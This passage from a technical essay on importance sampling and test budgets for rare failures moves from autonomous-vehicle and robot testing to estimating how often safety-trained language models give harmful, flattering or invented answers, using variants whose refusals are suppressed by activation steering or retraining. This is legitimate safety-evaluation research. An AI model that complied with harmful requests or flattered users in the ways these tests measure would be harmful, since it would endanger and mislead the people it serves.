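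Direct Monte Carlo gives an independent answer when failures are common enough, but they were too rare in Owen's software project. The importance sampling estimate implies an expected 0.32 overruns in 10,000 direct runs, and Owen saw two. If the estimate were right, two or more overruns would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the comparison is largely inconclusive.

The tester can make failures more common by relaxing the definition of failure. Suppose a gust beyond 2 in either direction counts as a failure. Ten thousand direct tests then give a risk of about 0.046, with a standard error of 0.002. Ten thousand tests from the q centred at 4 give about 0.023, with a standard error of 0.001. These 20,000 tests are enough to show clearly that the estimates disagree. The check works because the downward gusts that q neglects already cause failures at the easier limit. If downward gusts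 caused failures only beyond 4, the two estimates would agree and the tester would still be missing half of the risk.

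## Can the number of tests be fixed before testing begins?

Every check in the previous section uses results from the run it is supposed to judge. A tester could instead calculate the number of tests in advance and run exactly that many. Capito and colleagues propose this for robots and vehicles, using the divergence between the nominal and importance distributions. (Their conference version has a different title, *Enhancing Repeatability and Reliability of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing* (2025).)

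### Stopping on estimated precision

They were responding to a problem with NADE, the Naturalistic and Adversarial Driving Environment, which tests automated cars on a simulated motorway. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, took p from records of human driving. At each one-second step, their program multiplies the natural probability of every manoeuvre open to each nearby car by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre leads to a crash with the car under test. It adds up these products for each nearby car, and the car with the highest total may then drive more dangerously than under p, while the others drive naturally. The program changes fewer than 2% of nearby cars' manoeuvres, which avoids distorting traffic that has no bearing on a crash.

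Feng and colleagues ran tests of 400 metres each and stopped when the relative half-width (half the confidence interval's width divided by the estimate) fell to 0.3. One of their cars crashed about 1.6 times in ten million tests under p. Reaching that half-width for this car took 23,200 tests in NADE and 141 million in natural traffic. But when they repeated the NADE runs ten times at each of three settings, the average number of tests was between 2,270 and 9,400, so the stopping point evidently varies a great deal.

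Capito and colleagues ran the public NADE code 100 times on one car and got 100 different risk estimates, which is unsurprising because two weighted averages almost never match exactly. The number of tests also varied widely between runs, and its maximum fell from nearly 90,000 to about 4,000 when they switched to other cars that generally drove worse. A stopping rule based on relative precision should behave this way to some extent, since frequent failures take fewer tests to measure. But this variation means that a testing agency does not know beforehand how many tests a vehicle will need.

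Capito and colleagues therefore define two properties. A procedure is *repeatable* if two complete runs on the same system give exactly the same answer with probability at least 1 − b. It is *reliable* if it is repeatable and never takes more than a stated number of tests for any system in a given class. This definition of reliability limits the number of tests but does not limit the error. The class has to be restricted because, they note, no procedure can be efficient for every possible system. *On the Comparability and Optimal Aggressiveness of the Adversarial Scenario-Based Safety Testing* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2023) uses an impossibility theorem to dispute the common belief that concentrating on high-risk conditions makes testing more efficient.

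### Repeatability by rounding

The method for getting exact agreement comes from *Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022). Each tester divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and reports the midpoint of the interval that contains their estimate. All testers use the same random offset to set where the intervals begin.

Let t be the error bound, b the allowed chance of disagreement and e the allowed chance of a larger error. The intervals have width 2t/(b + 1 − 2e), and the tester runs enough tests to bring the unrounded estimate within

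t′ = t(b − 2e)/(b + 1 − 2e)

of the truth with probability 1 − e. Two such estimates differ by at most 2t′. The chance that an interval boundary falls between them is at most 2t′ divided by the interval width, which is b − 2e. Adding 2e for the chance that either estimate misses its target gives b. Rounding moves the estimate by at most half an interval, and this plus t′ is exactly t.

Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of tests. Since b + 1 − 2e is at most 2, a sufficient number is

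n = 4 log(2/e) / (2t²(b − 2e)²).

With t = 0.01, b = 0.1 and e = 0.01, this is about 16.6 million tests, or 4.8 million without replacing b + 1 − 2e by 2. Most of these tests are needed for exact agreement. An unrounded estimate comes within 0.01 of the truth with 99% probability after 26,500 tests, and two such estimates agree to within 0.02 at least 98% of the time. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that exact agreement requires more tests by a factor of order 1/b². A standard that accepts agreement within a tolerance avoids this increase.

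Capito and colleagues describe this count as independent of p and q. That is true of direct Monte Carlo, where every result is 0 or 1. In importance sampling, it is true only if no weighted result exceeds 1. If the largest possible weighted result is B, the count must be multiplied by B².

Rounding also hides rare failures. In the example above, the intervals are 0.0185 wide. Unless the random offset is very small, systems with risks of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 will both fall in the first interval and receive the same answer. That answer is half the offset, which is unrelated to either system.

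### A budget from the divergence

The main algorithm of Capito and colleagues keeps the rounding but replaces the distribution-free count with one based on D(p||q). It also needs R, the largest failure probability of any system in the class. The margin c below has the same role as t in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem.

1. Set the interval width to 2t/(b + 1) and draw the random offset.
2. Calculate D(p||q).
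3. Starting from c = 0, increase c in small steps until R · ( exp(−c/4) + 2√P_p(log w > D(p||q) + c/2) ) ≤ bt/(b + 1).
4. Run n = exp(D(p||q) + c) tests drawn from q.
5. Calculate the weighted estimate and report the midpoint of its interval.

(The printed formula for the midpoint leaves out the offset, which can double the rounding error.)

Capito and colleagues expect a standards body to specify p and the testers to know q, so a tester can complete the first three steps without running the system. According to their theorem, the procedure is repeatable and has an error of at most t, except with probability 2exp(−2nt²). It is also reliable if n stays below the agency's ceiling.

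The first test system was a simulated inverted pendulum, a one-metre rod with a one-kilogram weight on top and a motor at the pivot. Each test gave the pendulum an initial velocity of up to 0.9 m/s in either direction. Under p, the velocity had a truncated normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. The importance distributions favoured high speeds, at which the controllers failed. The second system was Rabbit, a simulated two-legged robot pushed by a periodic force as it walked. Here p was a truncated normal distribution over walking speed, force and frequency, and the importance distribution q was uniform.

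| | Pendulum | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers tested | 3 | 2 |
| Largest risk in the class, R | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| Error bound, t | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Allowed chance of disagreement, b | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Width of rounding intervals | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| Tests per run | 145,800 | 10,939 |
| Runs per controller | 100 | 35 |
| Distribution-free count with e = 0.01 | 7,300 | 1,800 |

For each controller, all runs gave the same answer. With a stopping rule based on relative half-width, no two pendulum runs agreed. For Rabbit, Capito and colleagues paired each of 35 such runs of one controller with each of 35 runs of the other. In 35 of the 1,225 pairs, the riskier controller appeared safer.

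The perfect agreement is little evidence about the divergence. If a pendulum controller has a risk of 0.3, even 145,800 direct tests give a standard error of about 0.0012, and the intervals are more than 100 times as wide as that. Two runs therefore disagree only if the risk is very close to a boundary between intervals. Intervals this wide also leave only three or four possible answers for any risk up to 0.3.

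The divergence also plays a minor part in setting the number of tests. If q equaled p, the third step would still give (0.3 × 1.4/0.04)⁴, or about 12,200 tests for the pendulum, so the divergence multiplies the number by at most 12.

Capito and colleagues report that their algorithm generally needs fewer tests than the distribution-free count, but in the table it needs more when e is 0.01. One comparison favours their algorithm by setting e to the tiny probability in their theorem. The distribution-free count is then 4/b² times as large as the algorithm's, whatever the divergence. For the pendulum, that count is 3.6 million tests, at an error probability of 2exp(−2,916), which is smaller than most testers would need.

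### Does the proof support the budget?

The algorithm uses the overall divergence D(p||q), not the failure-conditioned divergence. Its budget is smallest when q equals p, because D(p||q) and the probability term are then both zero, so by this formula importance sampling can never reduce the number of tests.

The earlier example of gusts of 4 or more shows how far this can mislead. With the pendulum's settings for R, t and b, the algorithm gives about 12,200 tests for draws from p and 26 trillion for draws from a normal distribution with mean 4. Yet 12,200 tests from p would most likely contain no failure, while 451 tests from the normal distribution are enough to estimate the risk with a relative standard error of 10%.

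The proof also uses the wrong value for the factor ‖f‖ in the general theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis. The factor is √P(A) here and can be as large as √R, but Capito and colleagues use R, which is smaller. If the probability term is zero, correcting this multiplies the number of tests by 1/R². The pendulum would then need about 1.6 million tests and Rabbit about 89,000.

The slip is far more serious for rare failures. Suppose a tester wants an error of at most a tenth of R, with b = 0.4 and q equal to p. The published condition gives 35⁴, or about 1.5 million tests, however small R is. If the risk is one in a billion, that many tests would almost certainly produce no failures. The corrected condition gives 1.5 million divided by R², which is 1.5 × 10²⁴ tests for that risk.

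The error probability 2exp(−2nt²) comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof applies as if no weighted result could exceed 1. Suppose one failing condition has probability 0.1 under p and 0.0001 under q. Its weight is 1,000, so after 2,000 tests the estimate can only be a multiple of 0.5. It is therefore always at least 0.1 away from the true risk of 0.1, although the formula gives such an error a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. The algorithm's search for c would avoid this error by requiring about 550,000 tests, but the proof would still not justify the stated probability.

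The assumption is plausible for the pendulum, because q favours the high speeds that cause failures. It is more doubtful for Rabbit, where q is uniform and gives conditions near the centre of p less probability than p does. Any failures there have weights above 1.

The repeatability claim still holds if R is replaced by √R, and proving it doesn't require Hoeffding's inequality. If the average error of one estimate is at most bt/(b + 1), two estimates differ on average by at most twice that. The chance that they round to different values is at most this bound divided by the interval width, which is b. The average error after rounding is at most t. By Markov's inequality, the chance of an error above 2t is at most b/(2b + 1), or 22% for b = 0.4, which is a much weaker guarantee than the published one.

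### Which risks can an advance budget cover?

The published algorithm bounds the absolute error, so it is informative only when failures are common, occurring in roughly one test in ten or more. For a risk of 1%, with t = 0.003 and b = 0.4, the corrected budget is at least 185 million tests. The distribution-free count is 8.2 million tests, and direct Monte Carlo reaches a relative standard error of 10% after 9,900.

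A tester can still use the variance formula to fix the number of tests for a rare failure in advance, if they know where the systems in the class fail. Suppose each system fails only in gusts above some limit between 3 and 5. The risks then range from 1 in 740 to 1 in 3.5 million. With q centred at 4, the chi-squared divergence from p_A is at most 11.2 for all of these systems.

The rounding must also be relative, with each interval about 18% of the risk. To keep the average relative error within about 10% and the chance of disagreement within 10%, the relative standard error must be at most 0.1 × 0.1/1.1, or 0.9%. A fixed total of 11.2/0.0091², or about 136,000 tests, is then enough for every system in the class. Direct Monte Carlo would need about 42 billion for the rarest failure. The fixed total is not enough for a system that also falls over in strong downward gusts, so the agency must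 separately justify the description of the class.

### Fixed budgets and stopping rules in standardized testing

The same research group has since returned to a stopping rule. In *Rethink Repeatable Measures of Robot Performance with Statistical Query*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2025) call the divergence-based budget less efficient than one based on the observed variance. They also could not apply the divergence-based budget to NADE, because they could not get the divergence from the public code. Their new rule stops when the margin in the empirical Bernstein bound falls to t, and then rounds as before. Of 100 pairs of NADE runs, 95 agreed. The longest run took about 1/600 as many tests as the longest run under the original rule.

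That saving is doubtful. The last term of that bound should be proportional to B, the largest possible weighted result, but Weng and colleagues print B². With their values of t = 3 × 10⁻⁹, e = 0.01 and B = 0.0001, the printed term falls below t after about 42 tests, but the correct term takes about 412,000. A tighter B would reduce this number. The largest result that Weng and colleagues observed was only 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, but this doesn't guarantee that larger results are impossible.

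For the same variance, the square-root term requires nearly eight times as many tests as the original rule, because the new targets for error and confidence are stricter. Unless something else in the set-up changed, the runs could have been shorter only if they stopped while the observed variance was still far too low. The rule also checks the bound after every test, which this version of the inequality does not allow.

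Weng and colleagues also drop the random offset and state that any fixed set of intervals will work. But if a system's true risk lies on a boundary, the estimates from two accurate runs will fall on opposite sides of it about half the time.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a two-part vehicle test. The first part tests the car in set situations, such as another vehicle cutting in, with a fixed number of cases. That number is the smallest that gives the required confidence, assuming that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. The second part estimates the crash rate with NADE, which uses importance sampling.

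Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both parts to Autoware, an open-source driving system, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They used roughly 33 to 99 cases per skill and ran each case three times. Autoware passed 6 of 14 skills. The fixed count makes the test easy to schedule and compare, but the test does not measure a small risk. A car that crashed in 1% of its runs of every cut-in case would have a 34% chance of passing all 36 cases three times each.

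A fixed budget can require far more testing than necessary. Autoware, for example, crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Direct simulation would measure that rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles, but a budget fixed for human-level safety would require 33 million miles.

Despite this waste, there is a good case for fixed budgets in standardized testing. The agency can charge manufacturers the same fee for the same work, and neither side can stop testing when the results suit it. A fixed n also keeps the weighted average unbiased, whereas deciding when to stop based on the results may bias it. Existing standards already fix the number of tests. For example, Weng and colleagues cite a European protocol for automatic emergency braking that specifies 134 scenarios.

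Test counts as large as those in the table are practical only in simulation. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Binary Success* that researchers can usually run only a small number of hardware tests to evaluate general-purpose robot policies. In one of Weng and colleagues' trials, 240 tests of a walking humanoid robot took three days. At that rate, the 10,939 tests for Rabbit would take more than four months per controller.

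## Does the relation hold up when testing language models?

Language models suit importance sampling well in one respect, because a tester with access to the model can calculate the exact probability of any answer. The nominal distribution p is the model's own distribution over answers to a fixed prompt. The model generates an answer x one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns an exact probability to each, which lets the tester calculate p(x). A failure is an answer that a judge, usually another model, labels harmful. The importance distribution q is the distribution over answers from a less safe variant of the same model, which researchers make by shifting the model's internal activations, retraining it or changing its instructions.

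The experiments so far test the relation only indirectly. They compare how many answers different methods need, but they don't report the failure-conditioned divergence L_A alongside those numbers.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) had earlier studied randomness in the prompt instead. They estimated how often a random prompt makes a given rare token the model's most likely next one. Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes their two approaches: importance sampling over prompts and extrapolation from the model's activations.

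### Small differences per token add up

Each token in an answer has a ratio, its probability under p divided by its probability under q, both given the tokens before it. The answer's weight is the product of these ratios, so the log-weight is a sum over tokens. By the chain rule, the divergence is also a sum over tokens.

This also holds for L_A, because p_A also writes one token at a time. Its next-token probabilities are those of the original model, multiplied by the chance that an answer continuing from that token is harmful, then rescaled to sum to 1. Nobody can calculate those chances exactly, because there are too many possible answers. Even GPT-2, a small model with 50,257 possible tokens, has about 10^47 possible ten-token answers.

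If p_A and q differ by an average of 0.1 nats per token, L_A is 20 nats over 200 tokens, and the critical sample size is about 485 million. If the variant writes only the first 20 tokens, those tokens contribute 2 nats, which multiplies the critical sample size by about 7.

The original model then writes the other 180 tokens and may turn back to a refusal. Let r(s) be the probability that it ends up with a harmful answer after the opening s. For a harmful answer that begins with s, the ratio p_A(x)/q(x) equals p_A(s)/q(s) divided by r(s), so

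L_A = (divergence of the openings) + (average of log(1/r(s)) over the openings of harmful answers).

If r(s) is always one half, the second term adds 0.69 nats and the critical sample size is about 15. If r(s) is 1 in 1,000, it adds 6.9 nats and the critical sample size is about 7,400. An early switch saves tests only if the opening largely determines whether the answer will be harmful.

### Ten to twenty times fewer answers

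Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without jailbreak tricks. For each request, they compared the one answer a model gives when it always picks its most likely next token with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with a harmful answer among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
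| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge may have wrongly flagged some of these answers as harmful. If it did so for one harmless answer in 10,000, it would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's real error rate is well below this, at least for that model's answers. But a measured risk of 1 in 100,000 could still come mostly from judging errors, which importance sampling doesn't remove.

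To build q, Angell and colleagues shifted the model's activations away from refusal. They could adjust the strength of the shift, the number of tokens the shifted model writes before the original takes over, and the share of the original's probabilities mixed in at each token. They tried random combinations of these settings on a tenth of the requests and used the cross-entropy method to choose the one with the lowest estimated D(p_A||q). They used a single q for each target model across all its requests.

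The tuning may choose a q that suits high-risk requests, which need importance sampling least. It minimises an objective that contains P(A) as a factor. For a single request this doesn't affect the choice of q, because P(A) is the same for every q. But if the tester adds up the objective over many requests, one with a risk of 1 in 10 counts a thousand times as much as one with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

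With 1,000 answers from q per request, most estimates agreed with the reference estimates from 10,000 direct answers. The average gap on a logarithmic scale also shrank faster than with direct Monte Carlo. In a separate comparison with 500 answers, the tuned q had a lower mean squared error than the alternative shift strengths on every model. Angell and colleagues say the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct Monte Carlo, for example 500 answers to estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000.

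They also estimated how often two of the models flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 innocuous but leading prompts for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for flattery, the rarer trait.

We can infer a divergence from the saving, although they do not report one. Direct Monte Carlo has an L_A of log(1/P(A)), so a saving of 10 to 20 times means that q lowers L_A by 2.3 to 3.0 nats. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, L_A falls from 9.2 nats to between 6.2 and 6.9, which gives a critical sample size between 500 and 1,000. If this inference is right, 500 answers are barely enough to reach the middle of the transition. The inference assumes that both methods need the same multiple of their critical sample sizes for a given error, which is false if the variant's weights vary widely.

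The reference estimates are too imprecise to check risks this small. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, 10,000 direct answers contain no harmful answer 37% of the time. Angell and colleagues leave out requests with a reference of zero, which raises the average of the remaining references to 1.58 in 10,000, so a perfect estimate would look 37% too low. Even at a measured risk of 1 in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

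Very low estimates are especially suspect. For one request, the estimated risk with Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², but after a slight rewording it was 0.0015. Direct sampling supports the high estimates. For a subset of 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 answers per request from Llama-3.1-8B. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the requests in their original wording, and for 61% when the researchers used the riskiest of 25 rewordings.

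No such check exists for 5 × 10⁻¹². An estimate that small from at most 1,000 answers means every harmful answer in the run had a weight of 5 × 10⁻⁹ or less. Phi-4 may be that safe on this request, or it may have other harmful answers, with a total probability of one in a million, that the variant gives no more often than Phi-4 does. A run of 1,000 answers would miss them 99.9% of the time.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the highest risk among many unseen requests. If a share F of requests has a risk below some level, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a risk above it is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but Angell and colleagues split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had rewordings on both sides of the split. The result shows that the method can predict risk for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier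 than predicting it for entirely new requests.

A rerun by another group gave worse results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three categories of harmful request with Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 answers per run. The average estimates over five runs were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. But in the first two categories, their variant gave harmful answers in 2.3% and 1.9% of tests, less often than the original model, at 2.6% and 3.8%. The critical sample size is never below 1/q(A), so a variant that fails less often than the original can't beat direct Monte Carlo. The rerun therefore shows that the tuning can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about a well-tuned variant.

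### Which answers must the variant be able to give?

Angell and colleagues require q to be positive wherever p is, and they treat this as equivalent to a finite D(p||q). The two conditions are equivalent for answers of limited length, because the number of possible answers is finite. An unbiased estimate needs only the weaker condition that q can produce every failure that p can.

A finite divergence also guarantees very little. Angell and colleagues keep the divergence finite by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into each token, or by switching to the original model after the opening. If the original model makes up 10% of the mixture, no token's ratio p/q exceeds 10, but the weight of a 200-token answer can still be as large as 10^200.

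The tester can avoid this by choosing one model to write each whole answer. If the original model is chosen 10% of the time, this is the defensive mixture described earlier, and no weight exceeds 10. The tester must then divide p(x) by the mixture's probability for the whole answer, whichever model wrote it.

Truncated sampling can break even the weaker condition. Many systems never use their least likely tokens. At each step, the software might keep only the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, and rescale their probabilities. If q is truncated but the deployed model is not, some of that model's harmful answers can't occur in the tests. Suppose each token of a harmful answer has a 1% chance of falling outside the set that q allows. If the answers are 200 tokens long, the tests can cover only 0.99^200, or about 13%, of the risk, so the estimate settles about 87% too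 low.

Truncating only p causes no bias, because answers that the deployed model can't give get a weight of zero. If the tester truncates both p and q, q must allow every token in any harmful answer that p can give. Using the same 95% rule for both doesn't guarantee this, because the variant ranks the tokens differently.

The weights must also use the rescaled probabilities. If q keeps exactly 95% of its probability at each step but the tester uses the untruncated values, every weight is too large by a factor of 1/0.95 per token. Over 200 tokens, that multiplies the estimate by about 28,500.

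### Events with a known probability

To check an estimate of one in 100 million, researchers need an event whose probability they can also find another way. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* uses events such as a given token appearing somewhere in the answer. The model's next-token probabilities give the exact chance that this token comes next at each step. For each ordinary answer, researchers can add up these chances until the token appears, then average the totals across answers. This gives a reference probability even if the token never appears in any of them. For the rarest events, the references had relative standard errors of about 0.7% with GPT-2 and 1.3% with the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2.

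The method retrains a copy of the model to serve as q. Training rewards the copy for giving the target token a higher probability, so training can start before the event has ever occurred. A penalty based on the reverse divergence D(q||p), calculated at every token, keeps the copy close to the original. The researchers also tried a chi-squared penalty, but the failures' weights then spread over many more orders of magnitude. As in the earlier examples, a sample from q usually misses the heavy weights that dominate chi-squared.

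The table shows how many answers it took to estimate an event's probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. The last column is the logarithm of the saving in answers.

| Model and answer length | Importance sampling | Direct Monte Carlo | Saving in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 10 tokens | 349 | 87 million | 12.4 |
| GPT-2, 50 tokens | 1,103 | 92 million | 11.3 |
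| Gemma-2, 10 tokens | 1,445 | 135 million | 11.4 |

Direct Monte Carlo needs about 3/P(A) answers to meet this standard, which is three times its critical sample size, because with fewer it produces no event in more than 5% of runs. If importance sampling needed the same multiple, L_A for GPT-2 would be about 4.8 nats for 10 tokens and 5.9 nats for 50. If the divergence per token were constant, L_A would instead be about 24 nats for 50 tokens, and the critical sample size about 20 billion. The divergence therefore need not grow in proportion to the length of the answer, probably because the penalty discourages changes to tokens that don't help produce the event.

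Simpler variants did much worse. Activation shifts fitted with a version of the cross-entropy method gave no measurable saving at 50 tokens.

These counts leave out training, which used 38,400 answers per event. One event, three common words appearing in a set order, had a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The retrained model needed 256 answers instead of 29,000, but including training, it took more than twice as much computing as direct Monte Carlo. For a similar event with a probability of 3 in 100,000, it took slightly less computing. Events that allowed the three words in any order were harder because q has to cover every order, and the savings were at most 196-fold, compared with 2,090-fold for a fixed order.

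The risk of harmful behaviour is even harder to estimate than the risk of a single token, for which the training signal matches the event almost perfectly. To estimate how often an agent deletes important data, a tester has to train on a substitute, such as the probability of issuing a delete command. If the substitute leaves out some of the ways the data can be lost, q may seldom produce them, and the penalty won't correct this.

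### Extrapolating from a less safe model

A tester can also estimate the original model's failure rate by extrapolation, instead of reweighting the variant's answers. At each token, the tester mixes the two models' logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities, with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the variant. The tester measures the rate of harmful answers at values of α where it is high enough to observe, fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate, and extends the line to α = 1, where the mixture is the original model.

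A straight line would be plausible if the whole answer depended on one choice between complying and refusing. The log-odds of complying would then be the difference between two logits, and so exactly linear in α. For small rates, the logarithm of the rate is almost the same as the log-odds. Real answers involve many choices, so the straight line is only an empirical finding.

An experiment tested this path extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B and a variant with its refusals suppressed, using harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of these requests the original model complied with at least once in 100,000 answers. Path extrapolation matched direct Monte Carlo with up to 30 times fewer answers and did better than importance sampling.

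The score for this task was the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. The score measures only how the estimates rank the prompts. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave it unchanged, so a good score doesn't show that any estimated risk is correct. The groups are also uncertain, since 100,000 answers can easily include no failures when the risk is 1 in 100,000.

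The comparison with importance sampling was also uneven. The variant generated every answer from beginning to end, without the early switch or the tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Its log-weights therefore built up over all the tokens, which is when importance sampling does worst.

A more basic objection is that the variant may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 1 in a million and another kind with probability 9 in a million. The variant gives the first kind half the time but the second no more often than the original. Over most of the path, the tester sees only the first kind, so extending the line gives an estimated risk of 1 in a million, a tenth of the true risk. The real curve flattens only at a rate of about 1 in 100,000, which is too low to detect with a few hundred answers.

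Importance sampling from the same variant would usually miss the second kind too. But its estimate converges to the true risk as the tester adds answers, whereas adding answers at the same points on the path only estimates the wrong line more precisely.

### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Another way to avoid a large divergence is to approach the failure through a series of easier events. Let A₁ contain the most harmful-looking 10% of answers, A₂ the most harmful-looking 10% of those, and so on until A₅ is the failure set. Then

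P(A) = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001.

The divergence from one stage's conditional distribution to the next is log 10, or 2.3 nats. The five divergences add up to 11.5 nats, the same as L_A for direct Monte Carlo. But each stage has its own tests, so the critical sample sizes add instead of multiplying. Five stages of 10 tests require 50 tests in total, while direct Monte Carlo requires e^11.5, or 100,000.

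Five stages of 4,500 independent tests each (22,500 in total) are enough for a relative standard error of 10%, while direct Monte Carlo needs 10 million tests. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, gives a more cautious figure of about 100,000 tests for the same risk, or 20,000 per stage. It also warns that choosing each threshold from the same tests used to estimate its probability makes the running estimate depend on the path taken.

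Drawing answers from each stage's distribution is difficult. Engineers usually take the tests that passed the last threshold and change them in small random steps, but a small change to a text can turn it into nonsense. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by changing the model's activations, which are continuous. Like Wu and Hilton's work, it estimates the probability of a single token over random prompts, so its results don't apply directly to whole answers. For models whose inner workings the tester can't see, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies stages of increasing severity to pairs of prompts and responses.

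Whole answers can also be divided naturally into stages, because the model writes them in order. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) trains a network to steer partial answers towards the target. Training minimises a separate forward divergence for each length of partial answer, so that early mistakes are less likely to discard openings that would have led to the target.

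Zixuan Liu, Fangzheng Wu, Brian Summa and Zizhan Zheng combined this steering with a series of levels in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (2026). With Gustavo Didier, they then used a weighted ensemble method without the steering. In this method, the original model writes every token, and the tester changes only how many continuations each partial answer gets.

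Suppose 100 partial answers each have a weight of 0.01, and after 20 tokens five of them look suspicious. The tester draws 50 copies from those five and 50 from the other 95. The suspicious group keeps its total weight of 0.05, so each of its copies has a weight of 0.001, and each of the others has 0.019. The model continues all 100, and the tester regroups them at the next checkpoint. The estimate is the sum of the harmful answers' final weights. It is unbiased however the tester groups the answers, but poor grouping increases its variance.

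Liu and colleagues tried this on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model. They counted a toxic story as a failure, and its reference probability was 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each of the 40 runs used 14,336 stories. The figure for direct Monte Carlo comes from the variance formula.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Monte Carlo | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
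| Weighted ensemble, grouped by activations, then by toxicity score | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The better weighted ensemble was about twice as efficient as direct Monte Carlo, and the other three did worse than direct Monte Carlo. Liu and colleagues emphasise that their method's average was off by 4%, and that of Angell and colleagues by 35%. But these averages have standard errors of about 25% and 47% of the true risk, and the reference value comes from only 13 toxic stories, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

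The weighted ensembles have their clearest advantage when the definition of failure changes after the tests. Lowering the toxicity threshold for another story prompt made failures 6.6 times as common. When the old stories were reused to estimate the new risk, the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate 58% too low, and twisted sequential Monte Carlo gave one 61% too low. The weighted ensembles were off by at most about 14%. The other two methods had aimed q at the original failures, so q seldom produced the milder ones that the new definition added.
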